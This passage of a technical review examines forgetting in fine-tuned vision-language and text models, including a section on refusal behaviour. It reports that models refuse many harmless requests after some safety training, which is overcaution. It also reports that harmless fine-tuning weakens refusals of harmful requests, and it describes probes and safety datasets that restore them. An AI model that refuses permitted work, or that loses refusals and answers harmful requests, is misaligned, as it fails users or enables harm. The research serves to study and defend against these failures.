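Hancock and colleagues did not fully fine-tune Gemma on the same data, which leaves a gap in this evidence. OpenVLA had a different base model and far more robot data. A variant called ECoT is a somewhat closer comparison because it used the same collection of robot recordings as the Gemma experiments. It also learned to write out its reasoning in words before acting, but still scored zero or nearly zero on most of the general tests. The smaller dataset and the training on some ordinary text were therefore not enough to preserve its general abilities. That leaves LoRA, the learning rate and the base model as possible reasons for Gemma's better retention.

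The text format also has practical drawbacks. Generating one set of actions took a median of 6.1 seconds, and the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning data contain almost no examples of refusing dangerous requests. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) measured how refusals changed when developers turned the text model Vicuna into LLaVA-1.5. They asked both models the same questions without images. XSTest, one of their test sets, has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

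| Model, 7 billion parameters | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, before image training | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA, full fine-tuning | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 31.0% | 88.0% |
| LLaVA, full fine-tuning, cleaned data | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| LLaVA, LoRA, cleaned data | 21.5% | 88.0% |

Image training made the model more likely to answer questions of all kinds, including harmless ones that Vicuna had wrongly refused. A safety classifier flagged 247 training examples as harmful, and Zong and colleagues also ran the fine-tuning without them. This narrowed the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but both models still answered more than twice as many harmful questions as Vicuna.

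Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily than full fine-tuning from a small number of harmful examples. The evidence for this on XSTest is slight, since the gap between the two methods on the original data is nine questions. The gap was in the same direction for the larger LLaVA model and a second set of harmful requests. Training fewer weights clearly did not protect the model's refusals.

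In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) turned the text model LLaMA-2 Chat 7B into a multimodal model by updating all its weights, after removing unsafe text and images from the training data. The original model gave harmful answers to 10.4% of harmful text requests, and the multimodal model did so for 54.4%. The original model had also been far too cautious, refusing 68.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest, while the multimodal model refused 19.6%. Scores on general language tests hardly changed, so a developer who measured only those would have missed the change in refusals.

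Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent measurements in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions, which they tested on text requests. Most runs used unquantised rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices and only 1,600 examples.

How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. General instructions with helpful answers usually weakened them. After training on one such dataset, Alpaca, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose by at least ten percentage points in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. School maths and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, though maths training weakened refusals in one model by 23 to 35 points. General instructions may have a larger effect because they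 resemble the requests people make in chat, and every one of them receives a compliant answer.

Cao and colleagues also fully fine-tuned two of the models on the three general instruction datasets. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered, with the range across the datasets and three random seeds.

| Text model | Before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 53.5–84.4% |
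| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 40.6–70.8% |

LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning here, but both did enough to matter. The runs were not matched for how much they learned, so LoRA may have done less damage because it learned less. Changing only the random seed shifted results by up to 26 points.

Gemma-3-12B was the only multimodal model among the eight, and one of the more robust. It answered 7.3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and this share rose by ten points or more in 4 of its 15 LoRA runs, to between 18.1% and 23.6%. The requests contained no images, so the test covers only part of what users can ask the model.

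Fine-tuning can also strengthen refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama text model rose from 82% to 95% after LoRA training on harmless data. The rate reached 99% with SaLoRA, a variant that keeps the update away from directions associated with safety.

Lingshu-7B, a multimodal model made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical data, shows the more common pattern. In *The Forgotten Shield*, Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that it was better at medicine than its base model but scored lower on both general and medical safety tests. On HarmBench, a general safety test, it scored 0.475 when the harmful requests were in text and about half that, 0.238, when they were inside an image, so a text-only test would have missed the lower score.

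### Whether the model still recognises a harmful request

A model that answers a dangerous request may no longer detect the danger, or may detect it and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by examining the models' internal vectors.

They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the vectors inside each original model. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. This tests whether the information that distinguishes the requests is still where it used to be, whereas training a new probe for each version would have shown only that the information was present in some form.

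At the last token of the request, the probe scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time in all 138 models, even in one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests.

The difference appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed markers between the request and the answer. In models whose refusals had been weakened by fine-tuning, the gap between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to their spread, shrank to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% where refusals had survived. With its original cut-off, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position in the weakened models, but at most 3% at the end of the request.

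So the models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but this difference had less influence on the start of the answer. Similarly, in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, models that seemed to have forgotten biographies had kept the facts but lost the habit of answering. A probe cannot prove that a model uses the information the probe finds, but the gap between harmful and harmless requests just before the answer shrank more in models that answered more harmful requests (rank correlation −0.87).

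*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes a similar split in three models that take audio input. After harmless fine-tuning, the models still detected harmful content but refused it less often. It is less clear whether the same holds for requests that depend on an image.

In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 harmless medical conversations about images, replaced one answer in each with a short refusal, and added 5,000 normal examples. Fine-tuning LLaVA models on this mixture made them much more likely to refuse harmful requests that involved images. The medical questions contained no information about what is dangerous, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' safety training was "not lost but rather obscured".

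That conclusion fits the probe results, but the retraining experiment is weaker evidence for it. A model that refused more requests of every kind would also improve on a test made up of harmful requests, so a better score is only informative together with a measurement of how often the model refuses harmless ones.

### What safety examples restore

Adding examples of refusals works quickly. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images, roughly half of them harmful, with about 3,000 questions and answers. Each harmless image comes with both an acceptable question and a harmful one, so the model cannot learn to refuse from the image alone. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard together with 5,000 of LLaVA's original examples.

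| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions about harmless images, answered | 87.5% | 0.9% |
| Harmful images, answered | 72.6% | 0% |
| XSTest harmful questions, answered | 26.5% | 5.0% |
| XSTest harmless questions, answered | 91.2% | 77.2% |

The adapter more than reversed the damage on text questions, bringing LLaVA below Vicuna's original 9.5%. It also taught the model to refuse when images were involved, a situation Vicuna had never encountered. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave similar results and took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs.

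The safety examples need to include images. When Zong and colleagues used a text-only safety dataset instead, LLaVA refused every request in a set of plainly worded harmful text instructions, but it still answered 85.1% of harmful questions about harmless images.

Safety examples need to be mixed with ordinary ones. After training on VLGuard alone, LLaVA answered only 41.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 80.8% when the training data also included 5,000 general examples. The paper describes these as LoRA runs, but the second figure matches its full fine-tuning run. General examples without images worked equally well. Wang and colleagues point out that refusals make up about two thirds of the conversations in VLGuard, so a model trained only on VLGuard learns that refusing is usually right.

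Wang and colleagues also tested which features of VLGuard matter. In one LoRA run, they replaced the harmful images with unrelated harmless ones, and in another, they replaced the detailed explanations with a single sentence of refusal. Most of the models still refused almost every harmful request. One exception was a LLaVA model based on Llama 3, which answered 38.4% of requests written inside images after training with the unrelated pictures. For the most part, the models seem to have learned when to refuse from the proportion of refusals and their existing ability to recognise harm, rather than from the details of the examples.

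The timing of safety training affects the outcome. Lee and colleagues compared mixing VLGuard into the image training with adding it as a separate stage afterwards. They trained all the decoder's weights in both cases. The figures are percentages.

| Safety training | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, images | Harmless questions refused | General image tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
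| Mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Afterwards, on its own | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |

Mixing the examples into the fine-tuning data fixed the image problem with almost no downside, but left most of the text problem. Training on them afterwards, in a separate stage, fixed both, but the resulting model refused nearly three quarters of the harmless questions. That stage contained no general examples, which probably explains much of the excess refusal.

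Nearly all of the drop on general image tests comes from one benchmark, MME, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Scores on the other two benchmarks fell by only 5.2 and 2.8 points. MME consists of yes-or-no questions, so the model had probably begun refusing them or answering in another form, rather than forgetting what it had learned.

Some defences work without further training on safety examples. Zhao and colleagues restored refusals in the medical model by combining changes to the weights. They subtracted the weights of a version with its refusals removed from those of the original model, which gave a "safety vector" v_s. The difference between the medical model and the original gave a medical vector v_m. They then removed from the safety vector any part that pointed along the medical one:

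v_s − ((v_s · v_m) / ‖v_m‖²)·v_m

For instance, if the safety vector were (3, 4) and the medical vector (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4), and adding it would leave the medical direction unchanged. A search procedure chose how much of each vector to add in each layer. Zhao and colleagues report much better safety with little loss of medical skill. The search scored candidates on safety questions, so the method still needs some safety data for testing. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats lost refusals in text models as ordinary catastrophic forgetting. In its experiments, methods developed to preserve earlier tasks consistently reduced the loss, whether or not the user's data contained harmful examples.

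Fine-tuning on older safety data can make newer multimodal models that reason before answering refuse many harmless requests. According to *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Rong and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 21% to 95%. Fine-tuning on the dataset from *Think in Safety* (2025), whose answers include reasoning about safety, raised it to 64%. Both fine-tuned models would score very well on a test that contained only harmful requests, because such a test doesn't measure refusals of harmless ones.

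Refusal rates also depend on whether the input includes an image. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, without any fine-tuning, adding a blank image to text requests raised Gemma-3-12B's refusals from 76.9% to 92.5% on harmful requests and from 4.5% to 15.6% on harmless ones. A developer who tested the original model on text alone and the fine-tuned model with images could mistake this shift for an effect of training.

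## What is lost when fine-tuning runs follow one another

Developers often fine-tune a model more than once, for example to add a language and later a drawing style. Each run may look harmless when it starts from the released model, but the same runs done in sequence can seriously damage the model. The experiments in this section appear to have used unquantised weights, so they show what can happen to a QLoRA model but not how often it happens.

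### Three runs on one adapter

Janus-Pro-7B uses the same decoder for two outputs. One scores the next text token, and the other scores the next of the 576 image tokens that make up a generated picture. Colasurdo and colleagues trained 16-bit LoRA adapters on all seven matrices in each decoder layer, using material that the model handled badly. Training on material it already handled well would barely change the model, so finding no forgetting would prove little.

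The Welsh run from the first section passed this test. It cut perplexity on unseen Welsh by 76%, with an update 1.9% of the size of the original weights. Perplexity on general English from Wikipedia improved from 13.7 to 12.2, MMLU accuracy fell from 49.2% to 49.0%, and POPE accuracy stayed at 87.7%. A run on anime-style images, also starting from the released model, left general perplexity at 13.8.

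Colasurdo and colleagues then ran two chains of three runs. Each run continued training the adapter from the previous one. Chain A covered Welsh, then the anime style, then medical abstracts. Chain B began with the abstracts and ended with Welsh. The accuracy figures below come from smaller sets of questions than the figures above.

| After training on | Welsh perplexity | Medical perplexity | General perplexity | MMLU | POPE |
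|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.7 | 48.1% | 87.5% |
| A1: Welsh | 9.6 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 47.7% | 87.0% |
| A2: anime images | 4,634 | 140 | 230 | 47.2% | 87.3% |
| A3: medical abstracts | 40.8 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 47.7% | 87.3% |
| B1: medical abstracts | 40.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 48.1% | 86.8% |
| B2: anime images | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 | 44.0% | 81.9% |
| B3: Welsh | 9.6 | 10.9 | 12.4 | 46.5% | 87.3% |

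The image run that had been harmless on its own ruined the model's text when it followed another run. After the second run in chain A, the model continued "The most important scientific discovery of the twentieth century was" with "the" and then blank lines up to the token limit. It could still generate images, and had learned the anime style about as well as a model trained on that style alone.

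The third run repaired the general damage but did not always restore the first skill. Chain A ended with a Welsh perplexity of 40.80, compared with 40.77 for an adapter trained only on medical abstracts, so its Welsh training had no detectable remaining effect. Chain B kept some of its medical training, ending with a medical perplexity of 10.9, compared with 12.1 for an adapter trained only on Welsh.

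The size of the update was a poor indicator of the damage. In chain A, the update grew from 1.9% to 2.8% and then 3.3%, so the model that wrote normal English again was further from the original weights than the one that wrote blank lines.

All these results come from a single random seed except those for the two image runs, which Colasurdo and colleagues repeated once with a different data order and starting adapter. In the repeats, general perplexity reached 270 in chain A, compared with 230 originally, and 1,679 in chain B, compared with 1,950. The collapse therefore seems repeatable, but they did not repeat the third run to check how much it restores.

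### Why perplexity and accuracy disagree

In chain A, the image run raised general perplexity nineteenfold, from 12.2 to 230, but lowered MMLU by half a point. Perplexity depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct token, and the typical probability fell from 8.2% to 0.4%. At one position, the base model gave the correct word a probability of 36%, while the model after the image run gave a line break 84%.

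The multiple-choice scoring compares only the probabilities of the listed answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and the other three 10%, 5% and 5%. If the model starts to favour line breaks and all four probabilities fall by a factor of 1,000, the correct answer is still the most likely of the four, so the model still gets the question right. But the perplexity on the correct answer's token rises from 5 to 5,000. A model that writes only blank lines can therefore keep its MMLU score.

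This does not explain all the damage in chain B. POPE accuracy fell by 4.9 points, about five standard errors, so the model's ranking of the listed answers had changed as well. Its Welsh perplexity of 279,441 exceeded the number of tokens in its vocabulary, so it predicted Welsh worse than if it had given every token equal probability.

### Learning rate and the untrained output

Each run began at a learning rate of 0.0001, and restarting at that rate might have caused the collapse. Colasurdo and colleagues therefore repeated chain A's image run at a fifth of that rate. Welsh perplexity rose to 669 instead of 4,634, still 16 times the base model's. The model also learned little or nothing of the style. It scored 0.26 on the paper's main measure of distance from real anime images, compared with about 0.24 before any training and 0.13 after the normal run. In the single runs by Li and colleagues,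 a lower rate prevented most of the forgetting with almost no loss of learning.

A penalty on the text output worked much better. The loss for an image run with this penalty is

loss = image loss + λ_img·KL_img + λ_txt·KL_txt

The image loss is the usual −log p of the correct image tokens. Each KL term averages the following sum over the positions in a sequence:

Σ p_adapter(v) · log(p_adapter(v) / p_base(v))

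Here v runs over the possible next tokens, and the two probabilities come from the model with its adapter on and off. The sum is zero if the two probabilities are equal for every token. If the base model gives a line break a probability of 1% and the adapted model gives it 84%, while the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the sum is 0.84·log(84) + 0.16·log(0.16/0.99), or about 3.4. The weights λ set the strength of each penalty. Computing the reference probabilities takes an extra pass with the adapter off, but no second copy of the model. In QLoRA, the reference would be the 4-bit base model.

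The chains used a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 for the output being trained and 0 for the other, so an image run's loss did not depend on the text output. Colasurdo and colleagues repeated chain A's image run with λ_txt = 1. They calculated the text penalty on Wikipedia passages, and it was about 300 times smaller than the image loss. General perplexity ended at 13.5 instead of 230, and the model learned the anime style equally well. Welsh perplexity still rose to 169, four times the base model's. The penalty pulls the text output towards that of a model with very poor Welsh, so it cannot preserve what was learned in the first run.

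The missing penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because a single image run also lacked it and did no harm. The adapter's starting point must matter too. A text run may turn the rows of A towards directions common in text. Changes to B during a later image run might then affect text more strongly than they would in a new adapter, where the rows of A are random. Colasurdo and colleagues suggest merging the adapter after each run to separate the effects of adapter reuse from those of weight change, but they did not test this.

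### Less damage on the same model

In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also trained LoRA adapters on Janus-Pro-7B, but training it to generate images barely harmed its understanding. They first trained the model on seven tasks with text answers, such as captioning photographs and answering questions about driving scenes. They then taught it to draw 19 particular subjects, one after another, using 6 to 10 pictures of each. The average change per subject was +2.0 points on medical questions and −2.4 points on driving questions.

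Wang and colleagues' image runs used a tenth of the learning rate and half the rank of the Janus-Pro chains, and added some unrelated pictures to keep training stable. Any of these differences could have reduced the damage. They measured task scores, not perplexity, but a model that wrote only blank lines would presumably have failed their tests.

The seven text-answer tasks did interfere with one another. By the end of the sequence, Janus-Pro's score on a task had fallen by an average of 10.1 points from its level just after training on that task. It lost 17.3 points on a task where it had gained 45.8, and 0.1 on one where it had gained 1.6. Its score on MMBench, a general multiple-choice test about images, fell from 84.8% to 17.5% after the captioning task, then recovered almost completely during later tasks. Its MMMU score fell from 32.2% before training to 15.7% at the end.

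The model retained the individual subjects much less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between the first subject's pictures and their description fell from 0.58 to 0.06 after the model learned 18 more subjects. All four models in the study lost 84% to 90% on this measure. One of them, BAGEL, keeps separate weights for generating images, so learning to draw new subjects did not change its text answers. But the subjects shared those weights, and later ones still overwrote earlier ones.

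### Which matrices to train

Zhu and colleagues trained different parts of LLaVA-OneVision on five skills in turn, in one pass through 107,910 examples in total. These runs updated the chosen weights directly, without adapters. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over three orderings of the skills.

| Part trained | Target learning | Forgetting of earlier targets | Held-out forgetting |
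|---|---|---|---|
| Whole decoder | +31.8 | −23.5 | −23.3 |
| All feed-forward matrices | +31.1 | −19.5 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward gate and up matrices | +30.5 | −4.2 | −2.1 |
| Attention matrices | +24.9 | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| Attention matrices except W_O | +14.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −12.7 | −10.8 |
| Projector | +2.3 | −0.8 | −1.3 |

The number of trained weights does not explain these differences. Training the vision encoder, which has about 0.4 billion weights, caused five times as much held-out forgetting as training the gate and up matrices, which have 3.8 billion. Freezing W_down removed most of the damage from feed-forward training and reduced learning by only 0.6 points. W_O also affects the final scores directly, but training it did little harm.

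As with Janus-Pro, tests after single runs gave little warning of the loss from successive runs. When Zhu and colleagues trained the whole decoder on one skill at a time, always starting from the released model, the held-out average fell by 2.8 points. When they trained the skills one after another, the loss depended heavily on the order. It was 9.5 points in the main order (birds, counting, medical questions, reading text, telling the time), which means the losses in the other two orders averaged about 30. One of those orders ended with counting, so no later task could undo the effects of training on it.

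Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two other model families, which they tested only in the main order. They trained the encoder and projector together in these models.

| Part trained | LLaVA-NeXT, learning | LLaVA-NeXT, held-out | Qwen2.5-VL, learning | Qwen2.5-VL, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole decoder | +36.2 | −35.9 | +16.8 | −24.6 |
| All feed-forward matrices | +34.9 | −16.3 | +17.7 | −10.9 |
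| Gate and up matrices | +28.0 | −8.7 | +16.8 | −4.6 |
| Attention matrices | +28.3 | −7.7 | +16.1 | +0.6 |
| Encoder and projector | +0.1 | −13.4 | +12.1 | −6.2 |

Of these options, training only the attention matrices best preserved held-out abilities in both models. LLaVA-NeXT still lost almost eight points, so choosing which matrices to train reduces forgetting but does not reliably prevent it.

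### The number-word probe

Fine-tuning on counting did the most damage in the main task order, and Zhu and colleagues suspected that it had taught the model to answer everything with numbers. To test this, they had the model caption a fixed set of 100 pictures. Before each token, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "4" or "seven", and they averaged these values over all positions and pictures. For example, a four-token caption with values of 0.01, 0.60, 0.02 and 0.01 has an average of 0.16.

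Training the whole decoder or all the feed-forward matrices on counting raised this average sharply, while training only attention kept it close to the base model's value. The correlation with held-out losses, given in the first section, could arise because longer training increases both, so the results after the next task are better evidence.

When the decoder was next fine-tuned on medical questions, its bias towards numbers declined and its held-out average rose from 66.4% to 74.3%. ChartQA rose from 66.9% to 78.4%, although questions about medical pictures are unlikely to have taught the model to read charts. After the counting stage, the model had responded to a request to summarise a photograph of a bed with "There is 1 pillows in this image." After the medical stage, it described the bed and its headboard again.

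Qwen2.5-VL recovered from a much larger drop. With the whole decoder trained, its accuracy on bird species was 93.8% after the bird stage, 0.0% after counting and 91.5% at the end, with no further bird training. Later questions about medical images, printed text and clocks could not have taught it the species, so it must have kept most of that knowledge. When only the feed-forward matrices were trained, its held-out average fell from 74.3% to 7.4% after counting and returned to 74.0% after the medical stage. The model had clearly stopped giving valid answers after counting, as with the near-zero POPE score after robot training.

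Fine-tuning on a new task can also teach a model a new habit. Training LLaVA-OneVision to tell the time lowered its held-out average from 74.1% to 66.9%, and the sequence included no later task from which to measure how much of that loss was recoverable.

Two further experiments support the explanation. Most of the change in the model's output scores came from its last four or five layers. When Zhu and colleagues froze the last five of the 28 layers and trained the rest, the model learned about as much as when they trained the whole decoder, and it avoided much of the loss after the counting task. They also trained all the feed-forward matrices with a penalty for differing from the output of the model before the current task. In the main task order, this reduced the held-out loss from 3.6 points to 0.5, while average learning fell from 32.0 to 29.5. Unlike the reference model in the Janus-Pro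 experiment, this reference model already has the skills from earlier runs, so the penalty can help preserve them too.

### LoRA in the same sequence

The appendix also reports a LoRA run in the main order. Zhu and colleagues put adapters only on the feed-forward matrices, merged them into the weights after each skill and started the next skill with new adapters. The adapters had about 0.48 billion weights, which implies a rank of about 256. The next table compares this run with direct training in the same order. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and speeds are for four H100 GPUs.

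| Part trained | Average learning | Held-out, after counting | Held-out, at the end | Examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, LoRA | +20.0 | −0.8 | −4.2 | 1.27 |
| Feed-forward, direct | +32.0 | −4.2 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| Gate and up, direct | +31.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.45 |
| Attention, direct | +24.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 1.46 |

After training on counting, the model trained with LoRA had forgotten less than the one whose feed-forward layers were trained directly, but by the end it had learned 12 points less and forgotten slightly more. Most of its forgetting happened during training on clock reading, when its DocVQA score fell from 84.4% to 74.1%. It read 33.7% of the clocks correctly, compared with 74.0% when the same matrices were trained directly.

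The learning rate may have been too low for LoRA. Zhu and colleagues report a rate of 0.000005 for their LLaVA-OneVision runs and no separate rate for LoRA, which usually needs a higher one. A higher rate would probably have improved learning, but it might also have increased forgetting.

Direct training has a small speed advantage but uses more memory. The attention matrices have 0.82 billion weights, so training them directly takes about 13 GB at 16 bytes per weight. QLoRA also could not store them in 4 bits. A QLoRA user would instead have to put adapters on the attention matrices or on the gate and up matrices. Zhu and colleagues did not test either option, so it is uncertain whether their advice applies to adapters.

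Merging after every skill also causes the rounding losses described earlier in QLoRA. Continuing to train one adapter avoids these losses, but that procedure led to the collapse in Janus-Pro. A developer could instead keep a separate adapter for each skill and switch between them.

LoRA fine-tuning can cause far more forgetting than it did here. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) reports a drop of over 50% on one medical-image dataset after training on another. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that intruder dimensions can accumulate from run to run, which may partly explain this.

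### Erased knowledge and changed habits

Both main studies show general abilities disappearing and then returning after training on something else. The best example in Janus-Pro is the end of chain B, where training on Welsh brought medical perplexity down from 13,513 to 10.9. Some of the medical training must have survived the collapse, because Welsh text could not have taught the model to predict English medical abstracts, and an adapter trained only on Welsh did worse.

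The loss of Welsh in chain A looks more like erasure. Training on medical abstracts restored general English but not Welsh. Welsh perplexity also rose to 169 even when the text penalty kept general English normal, so a general tendency to write blank lines cannot easily explain the loss.

But knowledge may still be present in a model even if recall of it never recovers. Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B, a text-only model, on new facts and tracked facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but it never recovered when they were about real products and their manufacturers. They then removed the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts in both cases but also lowered recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

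The number-word account does not explain the Janus-Pro collapse in any detail. Counting taught LLaVA-OneVision a particular form of text answer, but the anime run contained no text answers. It is also puzzling that a single image run left the model's text unharmed, because its largest weight change was to W_down in the last layer, where Zhu and colleagues would expect damage to the output. That change reached 8.6% of the original matrix's size. Colasurdo and colleagues did not try freezing W_down, the remedy that worked for counting, in their chains of runs.

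The two studies' accuracy losses are not comparable either. Zhu and colleagues had the model write its answers, so a recurring fault in those answers lowered its score directly. The second model in chain A would probably have scored close to zero on a test of that kind, even though its MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

The retraining test that Zheng and colleagues used would help distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge in both studies. For Janus-Pro, the test could involve briefly training the final chain A model on a little Welsh and checking whether it improved faster on unseen Welsh than a model that had never learned any.

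## Whether quantisation makes forgetting better or worse

A QLoRA model can score lower on an old task because of both the rounding loss described in the first section and forgetting during training. Nearly all the evidence on how the two interact comes from text models.

### Four scores instead of two

To separate the losses, a researcher needs to train an adapter on a 16-bit copy and a 4-bit copy of the same base model, using the same data, and test each copy before and after training. This table shows invented accuracy figures for a general test that was not part of the training.

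| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit base, LoRA | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| 4-bit base, QLoRA | 66 | 60 | −6 |

A developer who compares the released model with the finished QLoRA model sees the score drop from 70 to 60. Rounding caused four points of that drop and training caused six. The 16-bit LoRA run lost eight points to training, so in this example QLoRA forgot less than LoRA but still produced a worse model.

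The two-point difference could have several causes. The 4-bit model may have learned less of the new task, so the researcher also needs both models' scores on that task. Its adapter may have corrected some of the rounding error, which would raise the "after" score without reducing forgetting. Or the difference may be due to chance, since it is calculated from four measurements, each with its own error.

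Dettmers and colleagues found that 4-bit training closely matched 16-bit training on new tasks. This does not show whether quantisation changes how much a model forgets, because two models can learn a task equally well and forget different amounts.

### What rounding removes on its own

The 4-bit model needs its own baseline on every test, because quantisation harms some abilities far more than others. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) tested three text models on passages that changed a fact about someone many times, such as their favourite colour, and asked for the latest value. After 64 changes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly 81.0% of the time at 16 bits and 68.3% in NF4. Over all the questions in the study, most of them easier, its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 96.5%. The other two models also got worse at tracking words through many changes, but Phi-3.5-mini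 improved overall in NF4.

Rounding can also remove memorised text faster than general ability. In *Bits and Memories* (2026), converting a text model with 410 million parameters to NF4 removed nearly three quarters of its ability to recite training passages and raised its perplexity on general text by about 70%. At 8 bits, the model lost almost nothing. Developers rarely fine-tune models this small, and larger ones usually tolerate rounding better.

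The loss varies between tasks in multimodal models too. *Rethinking Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several methods on Qwen3-VL-32B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. One of them, MBQ, lowered the score by 2.0 points on chart questions and by 5.2 points on a captioning test. The paper's own method kept 99.9% of the original performance on average. None of these methods is NF4, and the experiment involved no fine-tuning.

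The order of rounding and training also matters. Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge, such as private data. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that this knowledge often comes back when developers then round the model to 4 bits, because rounding undoes small weight changes, as it can when a developer merges an adapter into 4-bit weights. Fine-tuning in 16 bits and then rounding could reduce ordinary forgetting in the same way, though it would also weaken the new skill somewhat. QLoRA with a separate adapter does not have this effect because it rounds the model before training.

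### Two QLoRA models with incomplete controls

Retault and Berreby (2025), in *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, report three of the four scores for SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small text model with no vision encoder. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from images written out as rows of numbers. The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K, a school maths test that was not part of the training.

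| Model | GSM8K | Points lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision, untuned | 43.7% | |
| 4-bit, untuned | 19.9% | 23.8, from rounding |
| 4-bit after QLoRA, rank 16 | 14.2% | 5.7, from training |
| 4-bit after QLoRA, rank 1 | 11.1% | 8.8, from training |

At rank 16, rounding accounts for about four fifths of the total loss, but a developer who compared only 43.7% with 14.2% would blame fine-tuning for most of it. Rounding lowered scores on two multiple-choice tests of common sense by just 0.2 and 0.9 points, so anyone who checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

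Retault and Berreby give no score for 16-bit LoRA. They compared QLoRA with sparse adapters, which change a small selection of individual weights and place no limit on the rank of the update. The sparse adapters forgot less, and one scored 45.1% on GSM8K, slightly above the untuned model, though the researchers think this gain may be noise. But the sparse adapters were trained on the full-precision model, for one pass at a time instead of four, and with much stronger weight decay. Under those settings, even a dense adapter that could change almost every weight lost only 3.0 points. The experiment therefore does not separate the effects of sparsity, precision and training settings. QLoRA also learned the digits slightly better, at 99.5% against 98.4%.

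The loss was much smaller in a larger model. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) used QLoRA at rank 16 to teach the text model Qwen3-8B to write FORM, a language for the very long algebraic expressions of particle physics. The untuned model could not write a valid program without documentation. After training on 4,633 examples, it produced the right output on 97.7% of a set of fully specified tasks.

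| General test | Before | After | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 9,183 questions | 76.5% | 73.9% | about 240 fewer |
| GSM8K, 200 problems | 92.0% | 90.5% | 3 fewer |
| HumanEval, 164 programming problems | 63.4% | 62.8% | 1 fewer |

The MMLU loss is too large to be chance, while the other two could easily be. Chargeishvili concludes that QLoRA "effectively prevents catastrophic forgetting", but did not compare it with full fine-tuning or 16-bit LoRA. Full fine-tuning at a suitable learning rate might have lost no more. Chargeishvili also does not state whether the "before" scores come from the 16-bit or the 4-bit model. If they come from the 16-bit model, rounding rather than training may have caused some of the 2.6-point loss on MMLU.

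These results still show that QLoRA can teach an 8-billion-parameter model an unfamiliar language with a small loss of general knowledge, but they can't show whether 4-bit weights made that loss larger or smaller.

### The same training in 16, 8 and 4 bits

Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *When Less is More*. They fine-tuned the text model Llama-3.1-8B in three successive stages, separately at 16-bit, 8-bit and NF4 precision. The stages covered eight sets of questions about language and common sense, then GSM8K, then programming. Each stage was one pass through the data with rank-8 LoRA. They repeated the sequence with different amounts of replay, mixing in between 0 and 20% of the examples from earlier stages.

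After the first stage, the 16-bit model scored highest on the language questions, at 74.4%. The 8-bit model was within 1–2% of that, and the 4-bit model was 3–5% behind. Without replay, the 16-bit model then lost about 30 points on those questions as it learned maths and programming, and some of the eight scores fell close to chance. The quantised models lost less accuracy, especially the 4-bit one. With 20% replay, the 4-bit and 16-bit models scored almost the same, at 79.0% and 77.9%.

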